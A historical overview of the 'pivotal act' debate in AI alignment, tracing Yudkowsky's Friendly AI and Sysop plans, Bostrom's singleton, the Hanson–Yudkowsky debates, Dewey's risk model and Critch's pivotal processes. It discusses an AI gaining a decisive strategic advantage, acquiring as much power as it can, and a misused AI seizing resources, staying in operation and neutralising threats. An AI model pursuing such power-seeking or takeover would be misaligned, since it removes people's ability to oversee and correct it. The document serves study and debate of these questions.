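# How the pivotal act debate developed in AI alignment

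## What a pivotal act is and why people argue about it

A pivotal act is a single decisive action that ends the danger of somebody building an AI that destroys the world, or at least makes a good outcome far more likely. Most versions assume that this requires a powerful AI, so the first group to build a controllable one would use it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named and defined the idea, and most of the public argument over it dates from 2021 and 2022. Nearly everyone in that argument thinks AI could cause human extinction. Some see a pivotal act as the only realistic way to survive, while others think that planning one makes things worse, because a private company would have to prepare to use force on the rest of the world.

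### The people and the terms

MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began as the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. Its staff and their critics mostly argue on LessWrong, a public forum Yudkowsky founded for discussing reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the same posts appear. The record of the debate therefore consists largely of posts, comment threads and chat transcripts, and people often concede in a comment what they denied earlier on the same page.

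Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Alignment is the task of making an AI reliably pursue what its builders, or humanity, intend. The standard of alignment in this debate can be very low. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but that nobody knows how to achieve even that.

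The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that kills everyone and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI used the phrase in its 2017 fundraising appeal, where it explained that ending this period would allow a "stable period" in which people could work out, without hurry, what long-run future they want. MIRI wanted to end the acute risk period first because it expected irreversible decisions about the future to go catastrophically wrong if people made them under time pressure.

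A pivotal act is a single action that gets humanity out of the acute risk period, or makes that much more likely. The formal definition, in *Pivotal act* on Arbital (a site where Yudkowsky wrote encyclopedia-style entries on alignment), requires a large positive difference a billion years later, so curing cancer does not qualify. Candidates on the same page include a way to make some people much smarter than anyone now alive, and an AI that uploads human researchers, copying their minds into computers and running them at great speed.

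Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, proposed the main alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). In a pivotal process, many people and institutions each do part of the work, and together they produce the change that a pivotal act would have produced in a single step.

### The reasoning, and the step where people part

The case for a pivotal act has four steps:

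1. An unaligned AGI could kill everyone.
2. Once one group can build AGI, several others will soon be able to build it too.
3. If the first group builds a safe AGI and does nothing more, the others can still build an unsafe one.
4. So something must stop them.

Engineers usually get difficult things right after getting them wrong several times. Yudkowsky's argument for the first step is that the first serious mistake with an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would leave nobody to learn from it, and that what people observed in weaker systems may not hold for the stronger one. This forecast rests on argument and analogy, and no experiment could fully confirm it in advance. People outside the debate often object at this step, but most participants do not, so the later sections cover it only briefly.

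The second step depends on how long the leader stays ahead. In a September 2021 chat with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment, Yudkowsky guessed that the period when only a very few actors have AGI would last between three months and two years in the best case. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He based these figures on the view that powerful chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them, rather than on data. If he is right, an agreement among the largest companies to hold back would delay the others but not stop them from catching up, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Yudkowsky mentioned this exception in passing in 2022, and it later became much more important to MIRI.

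For the third step, he uses the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Under Critch's first post on the subject, one commenter asked why a safe AI in the lead could not protect people while other projects carried on. The commenter suggested that it might deploy vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked, or help rival parties strike bargains, but granted that safety work takes time, so a cautious project might lose its lead to reckless ones. The exchange left open how much of an advantage, if any, attack would have over defence in conflicts between AIs, and the third step depends heavily on the answer. If defenders have a comfortable advantage, one safe project might be enough for quite a while.

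The disagreement begins at the fourth step. "Something must stop them" does not specify who must act or how. Yudkowsky argues that if people could do the job without superhuman AI, they could do it today, and he knows of no such act. He concludes that whoever first has AGI must use it to do the job before too many others catch up. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch set out a similar argument and agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that some other project would probably build an unsafe one if the world allowed it. But he rejected the conclusion that the first group should therefore attack its competitors' hardware, because a company can show influential outsiders what its systems do, and those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

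Critch's title describes the conclusion as a fallacy, but one reader disagreed. The reader argued that people who favour pivotal acts picture a world in which most organisations do not worry about AI, and that telling someone in that world to leave the matter to the United Nations does not help. "Humanity should do X" is no plan if nobody can persuade humanity to do X. I would put weight on this comment because it traces the disagreement to a political forecast about whether evidence short of a catastrophe will move governments soon enough. In 2022 neither side had much evidence for its forecast.

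### Four features that separate the versions

The fourth step leaves so much open that two people can use the term "pivotal act" for quite different plans. The plans differ in who acts, what tool they use, whose consent they have, and how long the act takes.

The actor may be one company, one state, a coalition, or many bodies that never adopt a common plan. In 2017 MIRI left this open, and thought AGI might come from anything between a small Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration. Critch objects to getting the whole change from any single "agent-like entity", meaning a person, an institution or an AI system. The extreme case is a singleton, which the philosopher Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. People disagree about whether a pivotal act would put whoever performs it in that position.

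MIRI's intended tool for a pivotal act was a task AGI, which carries out limited, specified tasks and does not run the world on its own judgement. MIRI wanted it to have no more capability than the job required, since every extra capability is one more thing to align. Some readers took this as permission to skimp on safety, and others thought MIRI meant to build the system itself. MIRI corrected both in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explaining that minimal capability came on top of the greatest possible effort on alignment, and that the scheme described what the world would probably need, regardless of who built the system. A weak pivotal act would use an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky denies that any such act exists. He illustrates the power required with the example of melting all the world's GPUs (the chips on which companies train AI), which he says he does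 not actually propose.

A unilateral act is one that a single actor performs without the consent of those it affects, though consent is a matter of degree. Critch counts a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, so his objection covers nonviolent sabotage and mass propaganda as well as violence. Making researchers smarter, by contrast, need not interfere with anyone else's property. People sometimes confuse consent with the Overton window, the range of proposals that one can discuss in public without seeming extreme. Yudkowsky holds that every act strong enough to work lies outside that window. But governments can later agree to a proposal that sounds extreme at first.

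It matters both how long the change takes and how long it has to last. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon complained that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if a second plan makes use of it, so six years are enough if that plan needs six years to secure a good future. Another commenter doubted the idea of a single turning point, arguing that the safety of complex systems seldom comes from heroic changes. A defender of the term replied that AGI is a new kind of event, and that a rule of thumb about complex systems can't be used to determine whether AGI is an exception. The doubter answered that a heroic team of firefighters may save a nuclear power plant once, but most of the plant's safety comes from many layers of ordinary precaution.

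The four features can vary separately. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AGI companies being the ones to plan it. The features also constrain one another. A commenter on his April post described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which someone who could make an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no allies and a ruler of the whole world would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both kinds of ability.

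### Main dates, 2001 to 2026

The exact dates of most LessWrong posts below come from the forum's own index, LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*.

- 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design an AI with benevolent goals.
- May 2003: Bill Hibbard, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objects that the Singularity Institute neglects the political process.
- 2004: Yudkowsky revises his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.
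- 2005: Bostrom writes his note on the singleton.
- 2012: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI, by the dating of Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
- 2015: Yudkowsky's entry on the pivotal act goes up on Arbital.
- December 2017: MIRI describes a minimal aligned AGI as the likeliest means of ending the acute risk period.
- 15 November 2021: The September conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky appears on LessWrong.
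- 21 February 2022: A second conversation between them appears, on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts.
- 19 April 2022: Critch publishes his case against pivotal act intentions.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*.
- 7 June 2022: Raemon asks LessWrong's users to stop stretching the term.
- 17 June 2022: Critch proposes pivotal processes.
- 25 October 2022: Steven Byrnes publishes *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*
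- 5 November 2023: Johannes C. Mayer publishes *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*.
- 2024: MIRI lists the promotion of cooperation as a priority in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, and readers discuss it as a push to halt AI progress.
- 3 October 2024: Thomas Cederborg argues that shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy much time.
- 28 August 2025: Otto Barten calls for a return to the pivotal act in a revised form.
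- 2025: In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee defends its freedom to try many unusual things with small chances of success.
- 27 May 2026: A LessWrong post on brain–computer interfaces and human enhancement links back to Raemon's post on the term.

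## Friendly AI, singletons and the first mover, 2001 to 2011

The idea of a pivotal act began as part of a larger plan. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky wanted to build a single benevolent superintelligence that would look after the world from then on, not just perform one task and stop. Keeping dangerous AIs from appearing was only one of its jobs. He thought one AI could manage this because he expected an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces that idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then far surpass human intelligence.

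### One superintelligence for the solar system

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for a system that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the point where it can make real-world plans, however far it then develops. The last condition makes the problem hard because it rules out any design that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force, so safety would depend on the AI wanting the right things.

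The plan starts with a seed AI, an AI that can improve its own code. If it grows past the human level and is still Friendly, it becomes what Yudkowsky called the Transition Guide. It could, for instance, solve protein folding, order custom molecules from commercial laboratories, and use them to develop nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. It would also have to decide how much of humanity's future it should determine. Yudkowsky believed that power corrupts only humans, because evolution had rewarded people for abusing power and would not have shaped a designed mind in the same way. If so, he saw no good reason why the AI should not acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could.

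Yudkowsky expected the Transition Guide to choose the Sysop Scenario, in which one AI becomes the operating system for the solar system. People would own shares of matter and could do as they liked with them, but if someone tried to turn his share into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for example, the Sysop would refuse the operation.

Yudkowsky argued for one such system by imagining the alternative, in which each new superintelligence sets up its own realm. Most of them may be good. But if attack beats defence, sooner or later a newcomer will be an aggressor and take over everybody within reach. If defence beats attack, a sadist can create trillions of minds and torture them behind walls that nobody can break. He compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The argument works well against a world in which superintelligences keep appearing and nobody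 can stop the next one. It works less well against a world where several of them agree on who may build more, because that agreement would also stop new ones from appearing unchecked. Yudkowsky left room for such an answer. The programmers would not choose the Sysop Scenario themselves, and he would lose his reason for expecting it if someone showed that his two problems did not exist.

Yudkowsky cared much more about whether the first superintelligence was Friendly than about who built it. The Singularity Institute hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to help competing AI projects, including commercial ones, make their systems Friendly. The Evangelist would stay out of the Institute's own development work and so could sign non-disclosure agreements. If another project found itself in a hard takeoff, a very rapid climb to superintelligence, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Evangelist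 and tell nobody else, not even him.

Competition still worried him. He wanted projects to be able to hold back an AI's self-improvement while the programmers caught up, which he called a controlled ascent, but a project with a short lead would have time for only a short one. He guessed that Friendliness would take less than a tenth of the effort that went into the rest of the AI, so careless rivals would gain little by skipping it. With a great excess of computing power, however, a project could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Skipping Friendliness would then give careless projects an advantage, and he thought humanity might survive with ten first-rank projects but not with a hundred.

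Yudkowsky did not expect politics to help. He thought a committee would enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible, probably unbreakable laws like those in Asimov's robot stories, and he did not believe anyone could write a law that both guaranteed a Friendly AI and could be checked by a court. Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no "we" existed that could do this. He argued that if most countries banned AI, computing power would keep growing until AI came within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of a lone hacker. Anyone who claimed they could stop that growth, he said, should first try abolishing nuclear weapons as a test case. Hibbard's complaint in 2003 that the Institute neglected the political process was accurate, but the neglect was deliberate.

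### Whose wishes the AI should follow

The plan still needed an account of what a Friendly superintelligence should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B. The AI would apply this reasoning to all of humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky called this an initial dynamic because its purpose was to work out what humanity, extrapolated in this way, would want to replace it.

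Yudkowsky also wanted the scheme to give people no motive to fight over who programs it. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever and cautious enough to solve the technical problems, and asked what advice they would give an atheist American who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They would have to tell him not to trust his present judgement, and to include the whole world in his extrapolation, since he would never agree to include only Islam. Yudkowsky took that as advice to himself. He did not know whether careful projects that reasoned like this would have anything left to fight over, but he thought they could agree not to care while they did not know.

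Yudkowsky worried less about real terrorists than about brilliant, well-meaning researchers with venture capital, who were more likely to build a self-improving AI first and whose mistakes would be just as deadly. He therefore saw the race mainly as one against carelessness, in which the Friendly project had to finish before anyone else built an AI that could improve itself but was not Friendly. That is why the paper contains so little about hostile governments. But even a government that believed in the scheme could doubt that a particular group was carrying it out. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that regulators could not verify whether programmers had been honest with themselves in teaching an AI its goals, and a rival state would be no better able to check.

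The world's population would not vote on whether to switch the system on, either. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to stop the AI but not to steer it, and he considered appointing a Last Judge who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A libertarian correspondent objected that a majority's extrapolated wishes could still coerce individuals. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights to prevent this would be taking over the world. He accepted that his own approach was a choice too: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In another answer he described the arrangement as temporary, meant to give humanity time to grow up. The "stable period" that MIRI described in 2017 has much the same purpose.

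### A neutral word

Bostrom's "singleton" is a neutral term for the kind of world these plans would create. In a note he wrote in 2005 and published in 2006, he required that the agency at the top be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency could be good or bad. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code would count if everyone shared it and it included effective means of enforcement.

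Bostrom thought that a singleton could solve coordination problems such as arms races, but that if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Because the definition is so broad, people who argue for "a singleton" may have a treaty in mind while their opponents picture a tyrant. A commenter in 2008 remarked that if shared moral codes counted, the world already had a singleton and nobody would object to keeping it.

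### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so one defector or a small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to do a specific task.

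He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades, and history books tend to leave out the many movements that failed. Local strategies are usually the most plausible because they require less. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is far easier than pushing through a global political change. By the same reasoning, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a bad one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require unanimity.

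An easy strategy is useless if it doesn't fit the facts about AI, so he worked out which assumptions would make each kind of strategy the right one.

| Can one unfriendly AI cause a catastrophe? | What can Friendly AIs do? | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Not the first one built | A majority of them can protect humanity from an unfriendly minority | Majoritarian |
| Not the first one built | A single one, together with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Easy local |
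| Yes, if it is the first to cross a key threshold | The first to cross the threshold can prevent hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | Difficult local |
| Yes, even against the efforts of Friendly AIs | None can stop researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous, so humanity is doomed |

Yudkowsky planned for the difficult local case, in which the first AI to cross some threshold gains a large lead over the rest. He called this a first-mover effect. The threshold might be the point where each self-improvement sets off another, or where an AI gains fast ways of manipulating the physical world, and he imagined one reaching nanotechnology within about a week. His precedent was humans, who differ only slightly from chimpanzees but ended up with all the technology because they got there a little earlier. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he admitted he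 could not calculate this from a confirmed theory. Bostrom later called a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. The case already contains the core of a pivotal act, since the first Friendly AI makes the world safe from the AIs that would have come after it.

He also argued that planning for a first mover made sense even if one never appeared. A Friendly AI built to survive a sharp jump should also be safe without one, and people could then switch to making most AIs Friendly. A plan that relies on slow growth, however, fails catastrophically if a jump comes. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves out a political drawback. A group that expects a first-mover effect has reason to hurry and work in secret, which makes it harder to win the broad cooperation it would need if the jump never came.

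Yudkowsky also treated the power of a lone defector as a fact of nature that people could not change. He may be right about how much damage one unfriendly AI could do. But the number of people able to build one depends partly on who can get the hardware, which governments can influence. MIRI's later case for an international halt relies on this distinction.

Making people smarter first would be one way to avoid trusting the first AI. Yudkowsky had considered this at the start of his career and decided that it would probably come too late. Scanning a brain, running it on a computer and then upgrading it would take more computing power, and probably better brain science, than building an AI. Working on Friendly AI would have done no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, but waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal if AI was easier.

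### Total war or a singleton

From June to December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how far ahead a first mover could get. Hanson, an economist, expected the next great upheaval to come from ems, emulations of human brains running on computers, and doubted that one small group would leave everyone else behind. At the end of November, in a post called "Total Tech Wars", he objected to how Yudkowsky and others talked about leads.

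Hanson argued that every new technology benefits some people more than others, so people can describe any of them as a race or a war. A war becomes total when one side believes that the other will accept nothing short of complete victory. That side then stops cooperating, tolerates little dissent and puts everything into winning, which forces its opponents to do the same. Total war is therefore a self-fulfilling prophecy that one substantial group can start by believing in it. Hanson granted that a group that suddenly made the last breakthrough in brain emulation might become enormously rich and, if it thought it was at war, might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power. But he saw nothing in the technology that required this, and asked why it should differ from other big inventions, which firms mostly exploit for profit within a system of peace and property. He also warned that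 careless talk about total war might help to cause one. Critch made a similar complaint about hostile intentions in 2022.

Yudkowsky replied with "Singletons Rule OK". He held that the technology determines whether one party ends up with the option of becoming a singleton, so more peaceful language cannot remove that option. He also defended having a singleton, arguing that many agents who can attack one another spend huge resources on defence and deterrence and, without a central system of property rights, race to seize whatever is unclaimed. He thought a universe that could have been full of happy people would then mostly go to waste. In the comments he protested that he had never mentioned war, and he compared Hanson to a libertarian who overhears some socialists and accuses them of wanting babies to starve, when none of them had mentioned babies.

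The commenters returned to the problem of the walled-off sadist, and one suggested that a hundred concerned neighbours could point giant lasers at him. Yudkowsky answered that the neighbours could not tell from outside what he was doing. The commenter replied that a healthy society could check how its members used their resources, and that anyone populating a solar system would need suppliers, who would leave a trace. If that is right, a world of many powers can police itself, which removes one of the main arguments for a singleton.

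Another commenter defended the singleton on grounds of moral uncertainty, arguing that it could dissolve itself if people came to think it was a mistake, whereas nobody could recall colonists who had already spread across the stars. This is a good argument if whoever holds power is willing to give it up. A third commenter did not believe they would be, and expected a tyrant to eventually seize control, with nobody left outside to resist. Yudkowsky answered that Lord Acton's warning about absolute power applies to humans and not to a well-designed AI, but admitted that trusting the people who set the AI up was "not simple".

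He also asked Hanson what he would do if large, localised jumps in capability turned out to be real. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win, or failing that, to help those who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too early, since anyone convinced that such jumps were real should first ask how to avoid a war under those conditions.

Hanson's worry holds even if Yudkowsky was right about the technology. If one project could become a singleton, its rivals would have good reason to seize or sabotage it before it finished, and a promise to benefit everybody would not reassure people who could not check it. But Hanson's remedy works only if the jump is fairly small. If the jump is large, avoiding the subject protects nobody, and Hanson had conceded that people might have to treat a technology as total war if they had enough reason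 to think powerful others were doing so. The dispute therefore depends on how big a lead one group could get.

### The vote of June 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at a private event hosted by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that, compared to the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Hanson reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

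Hanson put his victory in quotation marks and said that it probably showed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates. Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost 7. Someone who had heard the recording reported that the number of undecided listeners had gone up. The debate therefore seems to have made people less sure without converting many to Hanson's view. It lasted about 90 minutes, whereas one reader had needed at least 20 hours to get through the 2008 posts.

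Hanson concluded that one AI team was quite unlikely to find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. The motion was broader than this, since he could also have lost it to a first mover that took several years or started out large. One commenter argued that a takeover was possible even if progress was gradual and public, because a single group might secretly make the last step from chimpanzee-level to human-level agents, and evolution suggests that this step could be small. Another pointed out that Hanson's argument does not cover states, which begin with a large share of the world's research and can keep secrets. Hanson answered separately that governments would not notice in time, and that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project had been an anomaly. The commenter replied that the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years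 after the United States, and that four years would be a very long lead in an intelligence explosion.

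## How the pivotal act got its definition, 2014 to 2018

By the middle of the 2010s, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI no longer thought the first AGI should look after the world. They hoped a more limited AI could do one thing that removed the danger of a hostile superintelligence, at least for a while, giving people time to work on an AGI that could. The task had to be big enough to achieve this, yet narrow enough that an AI could do it without first learning everything people care about. Such a task became known as a "pivotal act". Meanwhile, two writers at the University of Oxford had explained why somebody might need one.

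### Decisive leads and repeated risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public, made the size of the leading project's lead a central question. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Whether a project gains one depends on how far ahead of its nearest rival it is and how long AI takes to climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For example, a project six months ahead would finish a one-week climb before its rival had begun. If the climb took ten years, the rival would follow close behind throughout.

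Bostrom separated having such an advantage from using it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer the world. He thought a superintelligent AI would have fewer reasons to hold back than a human government. A pivotal act would be a limited use of the same advantage, in which the holder stops others from building dangerous AI and otherwise leaves them alone. Everyone else would have to trust the holder to leave them alone. A lead is most likely to be decisive when AI improves very quickly, which is also when its developers have the least time to find their mistakes.

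Daniel Dewey, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from accidents rather than rivalry. Dewey's May 2014 slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey 2014), described how a catastrophe could happen without ill will. Somebody makes a mistake in using a system that is extremely good at planning. The system then pursues things that are useful for almost any goal, such as improving itself, acquiring resources and staying in operation, and the side effects spread across the world as it builds infrastructure and neutralises threats. One use might go well, but Dewey expected such an accident to become likely over many uses.

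*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) argues that if every AI development project carries some risk of destroying the world, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until somebody ends the period of risk. If each project's risk is p, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that chance falls below one half after 14 projects and to about one in ten after 45. Halving p to 2.5% only postpones the drop below one half to 28 projects.

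The conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the first project had a 5% risk and each later project had half the risk of the one before, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving any number of projects. Someone who expects safety methods to improve quickly and spread to everyone would therefore see less need for a decisive event. Dewey expected many projects to be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution to the control problem, the problem of keeping a superintelligent AI from doing things its developers do not want. The exponential decay follows only if this expectation about how companies and governments behave is roughly right.

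A good strategy would also have to survive the arrival of governments, which might nationalise projects, regulate them or restrict them. Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- International coordination uses the incentives and powers that governments have.
- A sovereign AI acts on its own judgement, as Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would have done.
- An AI-empowered project is a group of people who use AI to end the danger but keep the decisions to themselves.
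- Another decisive technological advantage would give a group similar power by some other route.

MIRI's 2001 plan was for a sovereign AI. By 2017 MIRI was describing an AI-empowered project, and in 2023 it moved to international coordination.

### The first definition of "pivotal"

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon dates Yudkowsky's entry on the term to 2015. The original wording covered any event that would "make a large difference a billion years later", for good or ill. Such an event might settle a win or a loss, drastically change the probability of a win, or change the conditions under which people would later win or lose. The examples therefore included both an unaligned AI taking over the universe and a great enhancement of human intelligence. They also included a brain scan detailed enough to reveal the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, because Yudkowsky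 thought it would quickly lead to an unaligned AI modelled on the brain.

The neutral wording let Yudkowsky define an advanced agent as one with enough cognitive capacity to cause a pivotal event, positive or negative. This definition fits the view that the abilities an AI needs to save the world would also let it destroy the world. But the wording made it unclear how hard a pivotal event is to bring about, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 a colleague of Yudkowsky's, with his agreement, narrowed the entry to events that make things better.

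The good events on the list included an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising. Yudkowsky added that in the nice case it would do so only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage, so the idea that a pivotal act might hurt bystanders was there from the beginning. His borderline cases included a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that raised everyone to an IQ of at least 120. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, did not qualify, nor did making a billion dollars on the stock market.

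### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky called "pivotal" a guarded term, meaning that he expected people to stretch it and wanted them to resist doing so. The temptation comes when somebody has argued that a project is important and then learns that it matters less than he thought, because he can save face by finding a roundabout way in which it is still "relevant".

His main example on Arbital is a theorem-proving oracle. Two characters, Alice and Bob, discuss how to question a powerful AI that nobody trusts. Each time they find a way its answers might do harm, they restrict it further. They end with an AI that can only write proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A computer checks each proof and then throws it away, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This oracle may well be safe, but there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that certain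 theorems are provable.

Yudkowsky argued that even if advances in mathematics help with alignment, the oracle's contribution would probably make little difference to humanity's chances, because mathematics already advances for many other reasons. After the oracle had proved its theorems, other people could still build a dangerous AI, and alignment would be no closer to a solution. He allowed that somebody might think of a brilliant use for the oracle, in which case MIRI would make it a high priority.

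Yudkowsky also worried that grants meant to prevent extinction could go to other work. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher can be fairly sure of finishing a paper on how robotic cars will put truck drivers out of work, while nobody can promise to solve the problem of controlling something smarter than its makers. So the researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Yudkowsky considered this a bait and switch because the funder hears about extinction and then pays for something else. He granted that the harder problem might prove too hard, but thought the paper on truck drivers would be a good use of the money only if every more important project was also out of reach.

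People would not need a guarded term if they could calculate how much each project changes the odds of survival. Yudkowsky thought they were unlikely to have such numbers, so he used the strict definition instead. It succeeds in excluding the truck-driver paper, but it also excludes most diplomacy, because "friendliness of nations toward each other" was one of his own examples of a large pool to which many things contribute a little. A treaty that itself stopped AI development would qualify, but the years of ordinary diplomacy that make a treaty possible would not.

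The attempt to guard the definition failed. Raemon thought most people had picked the term up from context without reading the entry. One reader of his post blamed the term itself, saying "pivotal act" sounds like something a literature professor or a journalist might say, and suggested a duller phrase such as "gigayear benefit". Another replied that people would use any jargon loosely, and that writers should explain what they mean.

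### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky also used a card game to define more exactly what he meant by an event that changes the situation. A dealer turns over cards from a deck with a few aces among many other cards. Each card represents an AI that somebody builds. The aces are superintelligences, red if aligned with human interests and black if not. The dealer continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the dealing.

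In the card game, a chess program or a voice assistant is an ordinary card. Some people argued that companies will build voice assistants and not general AI, because consumers want voice assistants. That amounts to saying that the deck has many ordinary cards on top, which doesn't remove the aces underneath. A joker that permanently prevented any ace from appearing would matter enormously, though Yudkowsky noted that it wouldn't necessarily be good, since humanity would also lose the red aces.

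| Change to the deck | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| The share of red among the aces rises from 10% to 90% | Pivotal, although the game goes on |
| The chance of a red ace rises from 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, but not pivotal |
| The dealing becomes 1% faster or slower | Not pivotal |
| Somebody adds or removes an ordinary card | Not pivotal |

Yudkowsky did not deny that raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point is a huge benefit if the whole future is at stake. But he reserved the word "pivotal" for changes after which people should plan differently, and they would do much the same at 51% as at 50%. He named no dividing line, so his definition doesn't settle whether raising the chance from 40% to 60% would count.

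But small gains can add up. If eighty groups each raised the chance of a red ace by one point, they could together take it from 10% to 90%. None of them would have done anything pivotal by this test, though a single group that made the whole change would have. Critch's term "pivotal process" fits what the eighty groups achieved. The strict test's usefulness for choosing good projects therefore depends on whether eighty such gains are available, and Yudkowsky doubted that the projects people usually proposed had much effect at all.

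The game also assumes that the first superintelligence ends it. In Dewey's calculation, a project that goes well does not remove the danger, because the next project carries its own risk. Drawing a red ace therefore ends the game only if the aligned superintelligence prevents anyone from drawing a black one afterwards. Yudkowsky believed it could, but readers who doubt this will find no argument for it in the metaphor.

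### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed

The same entry gives one example of an AI that changes the situation without resolving it. The AI knows a great deal about physics and engineering but very little about human minds. It is told to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it designs the device without simulating whole brains to test it. Its operators then upload about fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than ordinary people think.

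In one month of ordinary time, each researcher would live through 10,000 months, or about 833 years. Fifty researchers would have about 41,700 researcher-years in total. Yudkowsky cared most about the 833 years, because some work has to happen in sequence. A larger team cannot always replace one person who spends ten years on a problem, finds a mistake and starts again.

Uploading the researchers would not in itself save the world, because they would still have to solve alignment and might fail. But they would work faster than rivals trying to build a dangerous AI, and would have almost unlimited time to check their results. By uploading them, the AI would have changed the conditions under which people will win or lose, as the original definition put it. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the theorem-proving oracle. The researchers would be the only uploads in the world, whereas the oracle would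 be one more source of mathematics among many.

The advantage is smaller for research that needs experiments. If training an AI took a week, the uploaded researchers would wait about 190 of their own years for it to finish. They could still do mathematics and philosophy at full speed, which suited MIRI because its research at the time was mainly theoretical. The uploads also don't slow down rivals, so a rival two weeks from finishing a dangerous AI will still finish it in two weeks. The uploads are therefore most useful to a project that has a comfortable lead or can also delay its rivals.

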